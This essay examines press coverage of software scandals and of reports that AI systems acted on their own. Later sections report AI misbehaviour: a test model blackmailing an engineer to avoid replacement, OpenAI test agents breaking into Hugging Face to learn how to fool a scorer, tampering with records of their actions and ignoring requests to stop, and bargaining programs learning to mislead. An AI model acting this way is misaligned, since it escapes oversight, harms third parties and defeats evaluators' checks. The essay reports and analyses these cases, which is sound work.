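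ProPublica's reporters obtained the risk scores given to people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The table gives the results from the accompanying technical article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
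|---|---|---|
| Share of those not rearrested whom COMPAS had rated higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of those rearrested whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled "higher risk". Northpointe based its defence on the third row, where the figures for the two groups are close, so the label means roughly the same thing for defendants of either group.

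*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls Northpointe's standard "predictive parity". This differs slightly from calibration, which requires each score, such as a 6, to correspond to the same likelihood of rearrest in both groups. Other researchers had defended COMPAS as calibrated. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly met both standards but still had the unequal error rates that ProPublica reported.

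An invented example shows how this can happen. In group A, 50 of 100 defendants will be rearrested, and in group B, 20 of 100 will. A program labels 50 people in A as high risk, of whom 30 are rearrested, and 20 people in B, of whom 12 are rearrested. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people labelled high risk are rearrested, and the program identifies 60 per cent of those who will be rearrested. But in A, 20 of the 50 people who will not be rearrested (40 per cent) are labelled high risk, compared with 8 of 80 (10 per cent) in B.

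Chouldechova's equation gives the general relationship:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of the group who are rearrested, and PPV is the share of labelled people who are rearrested. The false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested who got the label, and the false negative rate is the share of people rearrested who did not. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, at least one error rate must differ between them. To cut group A's false positive rate to 10 per cent with PPV still at 60 per cent, the program could label only 12 or 13 people, and it would miss more than 40 of the 50 who were later rearrested. In Broward County, p was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

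Later in 2016 ProPublica itself reported that four groups of researchers had independently reached this conclusion. When Chouldechova interpreted the scores so that errors fell equally on both groups, the "higher risk" label was right for 69 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white ones. She pointed out that the courts would have to treat people differently to make outcomes equal.

Which standard is fairer depends partly on whose position one considers. A judge wants a label to mean the same thing in every case, but a defendant who will never offend again cares about the chance of getting the label by mistake. The mathematics also does not show that COMPAS was fair. Arrest figures reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes, so the gap between 51 and 39 per cent may exaggerate the real difference in offending. COMPAS was also not very accurate for anybody. In the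 original investigation, only 20 per cent of the people COMPAS had marked as likely to commit violent crimes went on to do so.

Other outlets repeated ProPublica's findings less carefully. The Independent's *Criminal justice software algorithm used across the US is biased* reported that black people were almost twice as likely to be assessed as higher risk, but left out that the comparison was between people who had not reoffended. That condition made the figure evidence of unequal harm. In the whole sample, COMPAS rated 59 per cent of black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Part of that gap would exist even if the program made no mistakes, because the two groups' rearrest rates differed.

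Other writers compared COMPAS with Steven Spielberg's film *Minority Report* (2002), in which police arrest people for murders that psychics foresee. Larson's *The futures of many prison inmates depend on racially biased algorithms* opens with the comparison, and Gawker's *This Program That Judges Use to Predict Future Crimes Seems Racist* called the software "Minority Report-esque". The comparison overstates what COMPAS can do. The psychics name the killer, the victim and the time, whereas COMPAS estimates how often people with similar answers get arrested. Someone who thinks of the film may worry that such software predicts too much, when Zilly's problem was that a judge trusted a rather limited prediction.

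The practice continued despite the publicity. Eric Loomis, another Wisconsin defendant whose judge had cited his score, argued that this violated his right to due process. According to Criminal Legal News, the state's Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Broward County told ProPublica that it had changed nothing.

### Robodebt

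Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported their income and asked them to prove otherwise. If they could not, it demanded the money back.

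Suppose a woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, correctly declares no earnings and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Under the invented rules in this example, a claimant can earn $150 a fortnight without penalty and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that, so she owes nothing.

Her annual pay is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The program counts $1,000 as her earnings in each fortnight when she had no job. It therefore calculates that her benefit should have been lower by half of $850, or $425, in each of those fortnights. Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of $5,525.

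The tax record and the division in this example are both correct. The error is using an annual total to decide what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The method works for people on steady wages, which may help explain why it looked reasonable to those who proposed it. But people who need benefits for part of a year are unlikely to have steady wages. An expert who examined the method for the official inquiry wrote on Austaxpolicy that it suited students especially badly, because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

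Officials had used averaging before, but only rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information, according to the inquiry's report, as quoted in the legal magazine LSJ. The new scheme was meant to cover more than 850,000 cases. It went back to the financial year 2010–11, so people might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

By the end of 2016, news reports and campaigners had made the false debts a national issue, and some critics suggested that averaging was illegal. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department resumed it. A reader who compared the news stories with the official record at that point could have concluded that the journalists had exaggerated.

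The journalists were right, and the official record was wrong partly because officials had misled the people producing it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister at the time and later prime minister. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

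The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the averages were inaccurate as well as unlawful. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The trade publication Mortgage Business reports that the unlawful debts totalled $1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

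Press reporting was only part of the reason the scheme ended. The government kept it going for almost three years after the first wave of stories, and it took court cases to make the legal question unavoidable. The Conversation credits community activism, journalistic investigation, political scrutiny and legal aid together with winning a remedy for the victims, which seems fair.

### The Post Office and Horizon

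Horizon was an accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, that Britain's state-owned Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, recorded every transaction on it and regularly compared the cash in the branch with the amount Horizon showed. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster to make up the difference.

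Faults in the Horizon software could create a shortfall when no money was missing. At a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015, the screen froze while a sub-postmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. She pressed the key again several times. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

The Post Office could prosecute people itself, without the police or the public prosecutor. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office. For most of that period, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. Sub-postmasters could hardly produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of the system's faults. Many also thought they were alone, and some recalled helpline staff telling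 them that nobody else was having trouble.

Journalists reported otherwise long before most people had heard of the scandal. In May 2009 Computer Weekly, a trade magazine for IT professionals, published Rebecca Thomson's investigation into the cases of seven sub-postmasters who blamed Horizon for their losses. Private Eye, a satirical magazine that also does investigative reporting, began covering the story in 2011. Nick Wallis, a freelance journalist, followed it for more than a decade, and the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast an investigation in 2015. The Post Office kept insisting that the system was robust.

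The sub-postmasters won in court before their case drew much public attention. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, led 555 claimants in a lawsuit. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause false shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in a single judgment. A public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, gained the power to compel witnesses that June.

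### What the drama changed

ITV, a British commercial broadcaster, showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* on four consecutive evenings from 1 January 2024. On 10 January the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a law to clear the convicted sub-postmasters. Parliament passed it in May, and it overturned hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Many people concluded that the drama had done in just over a week what journalists had failed to do in almost 15 years.

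The scandal was public before the drama, whose writer could draw on the journalists' work, the 2019 judgment and evidence from the inquiry. Compensation schemes already existed, though they were slow. In December 2023, the government's own advisory board on compensation had even recommended to the justice secretary that everybody be cleared.

But the courts were still dealing with convictions one by one, and by January 2024 they had overturned fewer than 100. Clearing hundreds of people by Act of Parliament was an extraordinary step, because politicians were overruling criminal courts without looking at each case, and possibly clearing some guilty people. Ministers had known the basic facts for years without proposing such a law. They announced it within a week of the final episode, with an election due within about a year. The timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

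The drama therefore probably brought the law forward, and may have persuaded ministers to choose a bolder remedy than they otherwise would have. This fits agenda-setting better than any theory about changing minds, because few viewers can have approved of the convictions beforehand. More people now cared, and delay became more damaging to the government. The drama's influence also depended on the rulings, because without them ministers could have answered that a screenwriter had taken one side of a legal dispute.

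The drama also reached people whom the news had not. Soon after the broadcast, the BBC reported that about 50 more possible victims had contacted lawyers. In one scene Jo Hamilton, a sub-postmaster in Hampshire, follows the helpline's instructions and watches her shortfall double on the screen. Viewers can understand her fear without learning anything about databases.

### What the coverage got right and wrong

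Robodebt used a fixed rule and Horizon was accounting software, so neither was AI. COMPAS is closer to AI, because its developers used data about past offenders to build its formula, but it has little in common with a chatbot. These scandals are better evidence of what institutions do with software they trust than of what advanced AI will do.

On that subject, the coverage accurately conveyed three points. First, errors in software affect far more people than errors by individuals. A clerk who misunderstands the rules about income harms only the people whose claims she handles, but Robodebt applied one misunderstanding to hundreds of thousands. Second, the burden of proof had moved. An Australian who could not find old payslips and a British sub-postmaster who could not explain a shortfall both had to disprove a figure produced by a computer. Third, organisations defend their systems long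 after they have reason to doubt them. The Australian inquiry found that Alan Tudge, the minister in charge of the department in early 2017, had used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

The coverage was less reliable about who was responsible. The Robodebt program did what officials had specified, although its name, which critics coined, suggests a machine out of control. It would have sent out the same false debts even without any bugs. Better software would have prevented many of the shortfalls at the Post Office, but it would not have made the company disclose the ones that remained. In Zilly's case, a judge chose to use a score in a way its creator had not intended. Headlines about a "biased algorithm" leave out the people who made these decisions, as headlines about the 2010 crash did.

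Academic writing can omit the same details. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, list COMPAS among AI scandals as a tool "biased against black defendants", without mentioning the dispute about what bias means. Two of them work for Holistic AI, a company that helps businesses manage the risks of AI. The three also suggest that the true danger, that people stop taking part in decisions about the technology, has yet to appear on screen. *Mr Bates* had already come fairly close to showing this, as it depicted a company and a series of courts that had stopped questioning a computer.

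The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to a review, that departments explain in plain language how the process works, and that they publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. An expert could have found the flaw in Robodebt's rule in minutes. These measures would help whether or not a system uses machine learning.

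### A hiring system that learns

Publishing the rule would help less with software that learns from data. Derek Mobley, a black American over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. According to his complaint, one of them uses machine learning to detect which candidates an employer prefers and recommends similar people, so it could pick up a prejudice that nobody had written down.

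In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent and was therefore liable itself. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned, so the group could be very large.

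Workday denies discrimination and says that its customers, not its software, make the hiring decisions. The 2025 ruling established only that the applicants had enough in common to proceed together at that stage, without settling whether Workday is right.

Errors are also harder to measure in Mobley's case than they were in ProPublica's investigation. ProPublica's reporters obtained both the scores and the later arrests under Florida's public records law, so they could count the errors. A rejected applicant normally gets a short email, and there is no record of how well he would have done the job. To compare error rates as ProPublica did, an investigator would need Workday's recommendations, thousands of employers' decisions and some independent measure of who was qualified.

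## News reports of AI systems acting on their own, checked against the record

Developers of AI agents keep most of their records private, as Workday does with its recommendations. So when a news story claims that an AI system acted on its own, the best available record is usually a document from the organisation that ran the system. Readers can compare the story with that document but can seldom confirm that the document is accurate.

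### Facebook's secret language, 2017

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about programs that bargain in English. Two programs had to divide a few books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each. The researchers trained them on people's negotiations, then had them practise against each other and rewarded good deals. When both programs kept learning during practice, their sentences drifted away from English, because the reward didn't depend on grammar. One wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and went on repeating the last two words. The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they stopped one of the two from changing, which kept the other's sentences closer to English.

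In late July, newspapers in many countries reported the story. The researchers had changed a setting in an experiment, but The Independent claimed in its headline that Facebook had shut down its robots after they started "talking to each other in their own language". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", and the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes corrected it within days. The corrections did not spread as widely as the story, which USA Today was still debunking in 2021.

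The secret-language headlines also left out a more important finding. Some of the programs learned, without being taught, to ask for an item worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. This was early evidence that a program rewarded for winning may learn to mislead.

### The drone that killed nobody, 2023

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a conference in London about a simulated drone. He said it earned points for destroying missile sites, but its human operator sometimes told it to hold fire, so it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which organised the conference, included his account in a summary on its website. Vice ran the story under the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human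 Operator in USAF Simulated Test".

The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. The society added his correction to its summary, and Vice changed its headline. This correction spread more widely than the one in 2017 because the denial was itself reported as news within about a day. But people who had read only the first headline had no reason to look for a correction.

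The first reports accurately quoted Hamilton, a senior officer, but asking him for the date or results of the simulation would have exposed the mistake. He still maintained that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, since the story illustrates specification gaming well, but it is not evidence that a drone ever behaved this way.

### Blackmail in a test, 2025

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, along with a report on its safety tests. In one test the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and deliberately left it only two real options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of the runs in which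 the emails described the new system as sharing its values.

The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". The article explained that the company in the test was fictional, but the headline did not, and its present tense made the behaviour sound habitual. The 84 per cent blackmail rate comes from one contrived scenario and does not measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The following month Anthropic reported on similar tests of 16 models from several developers, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

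In the June tests, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of runs when it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with about 7 per cent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This counts somewhat against the view, held by some people who dismissed the result, that the model had merely continued a story whose plot pointed to blackmail. If it had only been playing along with an obvious fiction, one would expect more blackmail when it wrote that it was probably in a test. However, what a model writes about a situation may not be what drives its behaviour, and Anthropic later claimed that stories about evil AI had contributed to the blackmail.

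The test showed that a model could choose blackmail without anyone asking it to, but it can't be used to estimate how often a working assistant would face such a choice or to predict what the assistant would do if it had better options.

### An apology that nobody made

In January 2026, several newsrooms treated a chatbot's output as a company's statement. Users had been using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to produce sexualised images of women and girls. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, and CNBC reported that it was fixing "lapses" in its safeguards. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) traces these stories to Reuters, whose journalists had found an apologetic post on Grok's account.

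A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and Grok wrote one. xAI sent Reuters only its stock reply, "legacy media lies". Reuters later amended its story and headline, but other outlets had already adapted the first version. They told readers that xAI was repairing its product, based on text generated by Grok, which had no way to investigate anything.

### The attack on Hugging Face: how many agents?

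In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers without a person telling them to. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had carried it out.

Newport's *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?* collected some of the early coverage. The Wall Street Journal called the attack "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares", and the Associated Press joked that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, "did warn us". According to ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, the Austrian broadcaster ORF reported that AI had broken out, and Deutsche Welle reported that a model "went rogue". SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* found that US national media mostly followed the framing in OpenAI's press release.

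Two fuller accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

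In July, NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* attributed the attack to two models, while Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* described a single agent. Each running copy of a model can work as a separate agent. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant to keep them apart. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

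"Two models" was therefore correct, unlike "an agent," but neither phrase conveyed that hundreds of programs were dividing up the work. Like the films, the early coverage portrayed the danger as coming from one or two machines. In this respect, it made the event sound smaller than it was.

The damage was smaller than the word "nightmares" implies. Hugging Face said the intruder had obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. It found no evidence of changes to the AI models it hosts for the public.

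### What were the agents after?

Most early accounts, like OpenAI's first explanation, said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce an accepted form of answer within hours of making contact with each other. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

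In its August account, OpenAI still gives the search for solutions online as a primary cause. It also acknowledges that many agents continued the attack after they had an answer because they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Forlini (2026) reported the corrected motive the same day in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. But she called the attack an "elaborate cover up", which could make readers think the agents were hiding from OpenAI's staff. Some agents did tamper with records of their own actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about deceiving the scorer, not people. Nobody seems to have counted how many outlets corrected their earlier stories about stolen answers.

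### What people did and missed

Most of the evidence against OpenAI comes from the company itself. It ran the test with weaker safeguards than its customers get, and without the monitoring software that reads agents' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service, and staff wiped the messages when they rebuilt it. The people leading that work did not know what the messages meant, and the tests resumed.

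The choice of problems also contributed. Before the attack, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 problems, and some of those may have been impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had also given some agents far more time to reason than its products allow, and some took more risks the longer they worked. On 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked, OpenAI connected the agents to it.

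Reporters could not have known most of this in July, but they did know that OpenAI had lowered the safeguards, because the company had said so. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, complains that OpenAI presented its own failure as proof of its models' capability, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". She explains the failure by saying that "someone left the door open", which is too simple. OpenAI says that it had tested the barriers and that the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. But she was writing four weeks before that account appeared, and the missed warnings largely support her.

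Even the independent report depends on OpenAI, which set the period, supplied the data and could remove confidential information. The investigators took no payment and said the company had withheld nothing else important to their conclusions. They had six days in OpenAI's offices and more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. They warned that the model made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing, and may have made those agents seem better coordinated than they were.

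### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face "unprecedented". About nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own, the earliest from April, as the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström notes in *Going rogue*. The attack on Hugging Face may have been unprecedented in scale, but it was not the first time a model under test had reached the internet and broken into another organisation's systems.

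By the autumn, after further disclosures, Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* listed intrusions by OpenAI's agents into government sites, by Claude into four companies' systems and by Google's Gemini into three. With so many similar cases, summaries began to conflate them. One example is an AI-generated entry in a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The entry, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), implies that models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all attacked Hugging Face. But Wijk and colleagues found that the vast majority, and perhaps all, of the agents involved were copies of OpenAI's two models. The database carries a warning that its entries are not the OECD's official view, but a reporter in a hurry may notice only the organisation's name.

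### Recurring errors

These stories went wrong in a few ways that a reporter could often have caught with one more question.

| Error | Example | Question that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a hypothetical as an event | The drone, 2023 | When did the simulation take place, and what were the results? |
| Reporting a test as ordinary use | Blackmail, 2025 | Did the engineer and the company exist? |
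| Supplying a human motive | The secret language, 2017; Grok's apology, 2026 | What did the reward or the user's request ask for? |
| Leaving out human decisions | Hugging Face, 2026 | Who set up the test, and who was watching it? |
| Dismissing documented behaviour | Hugging Face, 2026 | Who reported it first, and who has seen the records? |

The last error is the opposite of the others. Haggstrom criticises Hedvig Kjellström, a robotics professor, for suggesting in the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter that the July incident might have been an OpenAI publicity stunt. An academic computer scientist then wrote to him to defend the idea. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI admitted anything, so a stunt would have required the victim to mislead the authorities.

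Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, denies that AI can take independent actions at all. Writing after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed Australian and American government databases, he argued that nothing seemed to have restricted the agents. That may be true of some of those cases. In the July test, however, OpenAI had given the agents no internet access, and their instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each problem. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, and a few declined to take part.

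This kind of dismissal is tempting because earlier reports were exaggerated. Someone who remembered the stories about the secret language and the killer drone had good reason to expect that the Hugging Face story would turn out to be exaggerated too.

### "Rogue", "escaped" and other human words

In September 2026 the AP Stylebook, which many newsrooms follow, reminded journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* repeats the guide's advice that reporters describe a system's function and performance, name its makers and mention the people it might affect. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, describes an earlier change to the guide that defined AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously on someone's behalf. Under AP style, reporters can therefore write that an agent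 acted, but not that it wanted something.

Some people in the industry objected, as *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) describes. The Russian technology site iXBT reported three of the replies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic said that a style guide should not draw such confident metaphysical conclusions. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that today's systems clearly think and understand. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made the most useful point, that people can use mental words to describe behaviour without claiming that anything is conscious. He noted that the AP's review of a *Transformers* film had described the robot Optimus Prime in human terms.

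Mental verbs such as "know" and "think" may be less common in AI news than this argument suggests. According to SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?* (2026), researchers searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news and found that writers seldom used such verbs with "AI" or "ChatGPT". *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a study of 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024, found that descriptions of AI as having a mind were present but not dominant. But a search for mental verbs would miss "rogue" and "escaped", which became the disputed words after July.

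Critics of the word "rogue" object partly because it implies a motive. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the system "was asked to do something, and it did it". Chad Davis argued more generally in *AI needs a new vocabulary* (November 2026) that describing AI in human terms can exaggerate the threat. In the same Scientific American article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, responded that "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He said hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

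Hobbhahn has the stronger argument here, because the agents broke the rules they had been given. Haggstrom recalls a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys everything else to make more of them. If that AI counts as "not rogue" because it never abandons its instructions, the phrase is not very reassuring.

The stronger objection to "rogue" is that it leaves out the people responsible. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the word helps OpenAI avoid blame for neglecting basic engineering. Bender and Inie make the same argument about describing AI in human terms generally in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026). They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named part of a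 program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood.

OpenAI's list of missed warnings supports Khlaaf's complaint about the engineering, but not her further claim that the models had no autonomy. A headline like "Rogue AI attacks company" would leave out the monitors that OpenAI had not switched on, while "OpenAI's negligence causes breach" would leave out the hundreds of agents doing something no person had told them to do.

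The choice of words may also affect the remedy. The day after OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut their systems down. One of them, Ted Lieu, said that powerful AI systems "can go rogue". Klonick thinks describing AI this way encourages kill switches over independent checks on how companies run their tests. In July OpenAI began to stop the agents once it noticed them, but a kill switch would not have helped during the days before anyone knew about the problem.

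The word "escaped" is accurate in that the agents crossed a boundary OpenAI had set. But readers may take it to mean that a model copied itself to another computer and remained outside OpenAI's control. According to OpenAI, the agents controlled outside machines from within the company's test system, and staff could end the runs.

A reporter can make an agent seem human just by quoting it accurately. When one agent found the others, it wrote "OH MY GOD!", but a model trained on human writing can produce such a phrase whether or not it feels anything. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as a civilisation and a conspiracy. The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", but they also got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop.

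Avoiding every mental word would make the events hard to explain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals when that helps to predict what it will do, an approach he called the "intentional stance". Saying that the agents were trying to fool the scorer fits his advice, because it explains why they continued after they had answers. METR's remark, quoted by Forlini, that the agents' most common reason for joining was "curiosity" adds a feeling that the explanation doesn't need. Even the columnist in Columbia Journalism Review who argues against human comparisons likens the agents to a child who works out a hotel's internet password with "a ton of motivation".

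In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. The term is sensible, but few headline writers will want to use it. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing what people use a system to do, and admit that the results can be clunky. But plain wording can be short enough for a newspaper headline, such as "OpenAI agents hack another company in test with lowered safeguards", and reporters had the facts to write that one on 21 July.

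## Surveys and interviews: what audiences fear and where they say it comes from

The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June, more than two weeks before news broke of the attack on Hugging Face. By then, 52 per cent were already more concerned than excited about AI, 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

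*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) compares these answers with Pew's earlier surveys. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 to 52 per cent between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. But since 2023, concern has risen from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fallen from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. The fall in the older group is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarming news has steadily frightened the public.

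### General worry and particular fears

Pollsters can get very different figures for concern about AI by changing the question. In March 2026 the American university Quinnipiac polled 1,397 adults. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), 80 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 52 per cent in Pew's survey three months later.

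The results probably differ because the pollsters asked different questions, not because concern collapsed that spring. Pew asked which feeling was stronger, whereas Quinnipiac let people report concern and excitement separately. In Quinnipiac's poll, 80 per cent said they were concerned and 35 per cent said they were excited, so at least 15 per cent must have been both. In Pew's, 89 per cent were at least as concerned as they were excited, and an editor could use any of these figures in a headline.

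Questions about particular harms are more informative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults, conducted from 16 June to 19 July, about AI's likely effects over the next ten years. Respondents most often expected negative effects on privacy and data security (69 per cent), followed by children's safety online (61 per cent), jobs (58 per cent) and the accuracy of online news (51 per cent). Yet only 39 per cent thought AI's overall impact on the country would be negative. In the centre's previous survey, in February and March, 57 per cent had expected AI to be good for medical research, so many people evidently expect it to bring both benefits and harms.

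People can also expect AI to cause harm without fearing that it will affect them personally. In June, 71 per cent of Pew's respondents thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found a similar proportion. But in Annenberg's spring survey, only 29 per cent worried that they might lose their own job or some of their hours because of AI. Part of the gap arises because 30 per cent of Annenberg's sample were not working.

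Chapman University in California asks Americans each year how much they fear a long list of things. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* describes the latest results, published in October 2026. AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, and the loss of human jobs to AI ranked lower but still in the top 25. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, so the summer's incidents cannot explain them. The rankings also depend on how the survey divides its subjects, since Chapman listed several separate fears about AI and a single question about AI in general might have ranked higher or lower than any of them.

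### Belief that AI could end humanity

Three American polls in 2026 asked about human extinction or survival. The table paraphrases their questions.

| Question | When | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 29 May–3 June | 27% said it was likely |
| How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 13–15 September | 63% said at least moderate; 37% said significant or almost certain |
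| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Published 30 September | 73% were at least somewhat concerned; 38% were very concerned |

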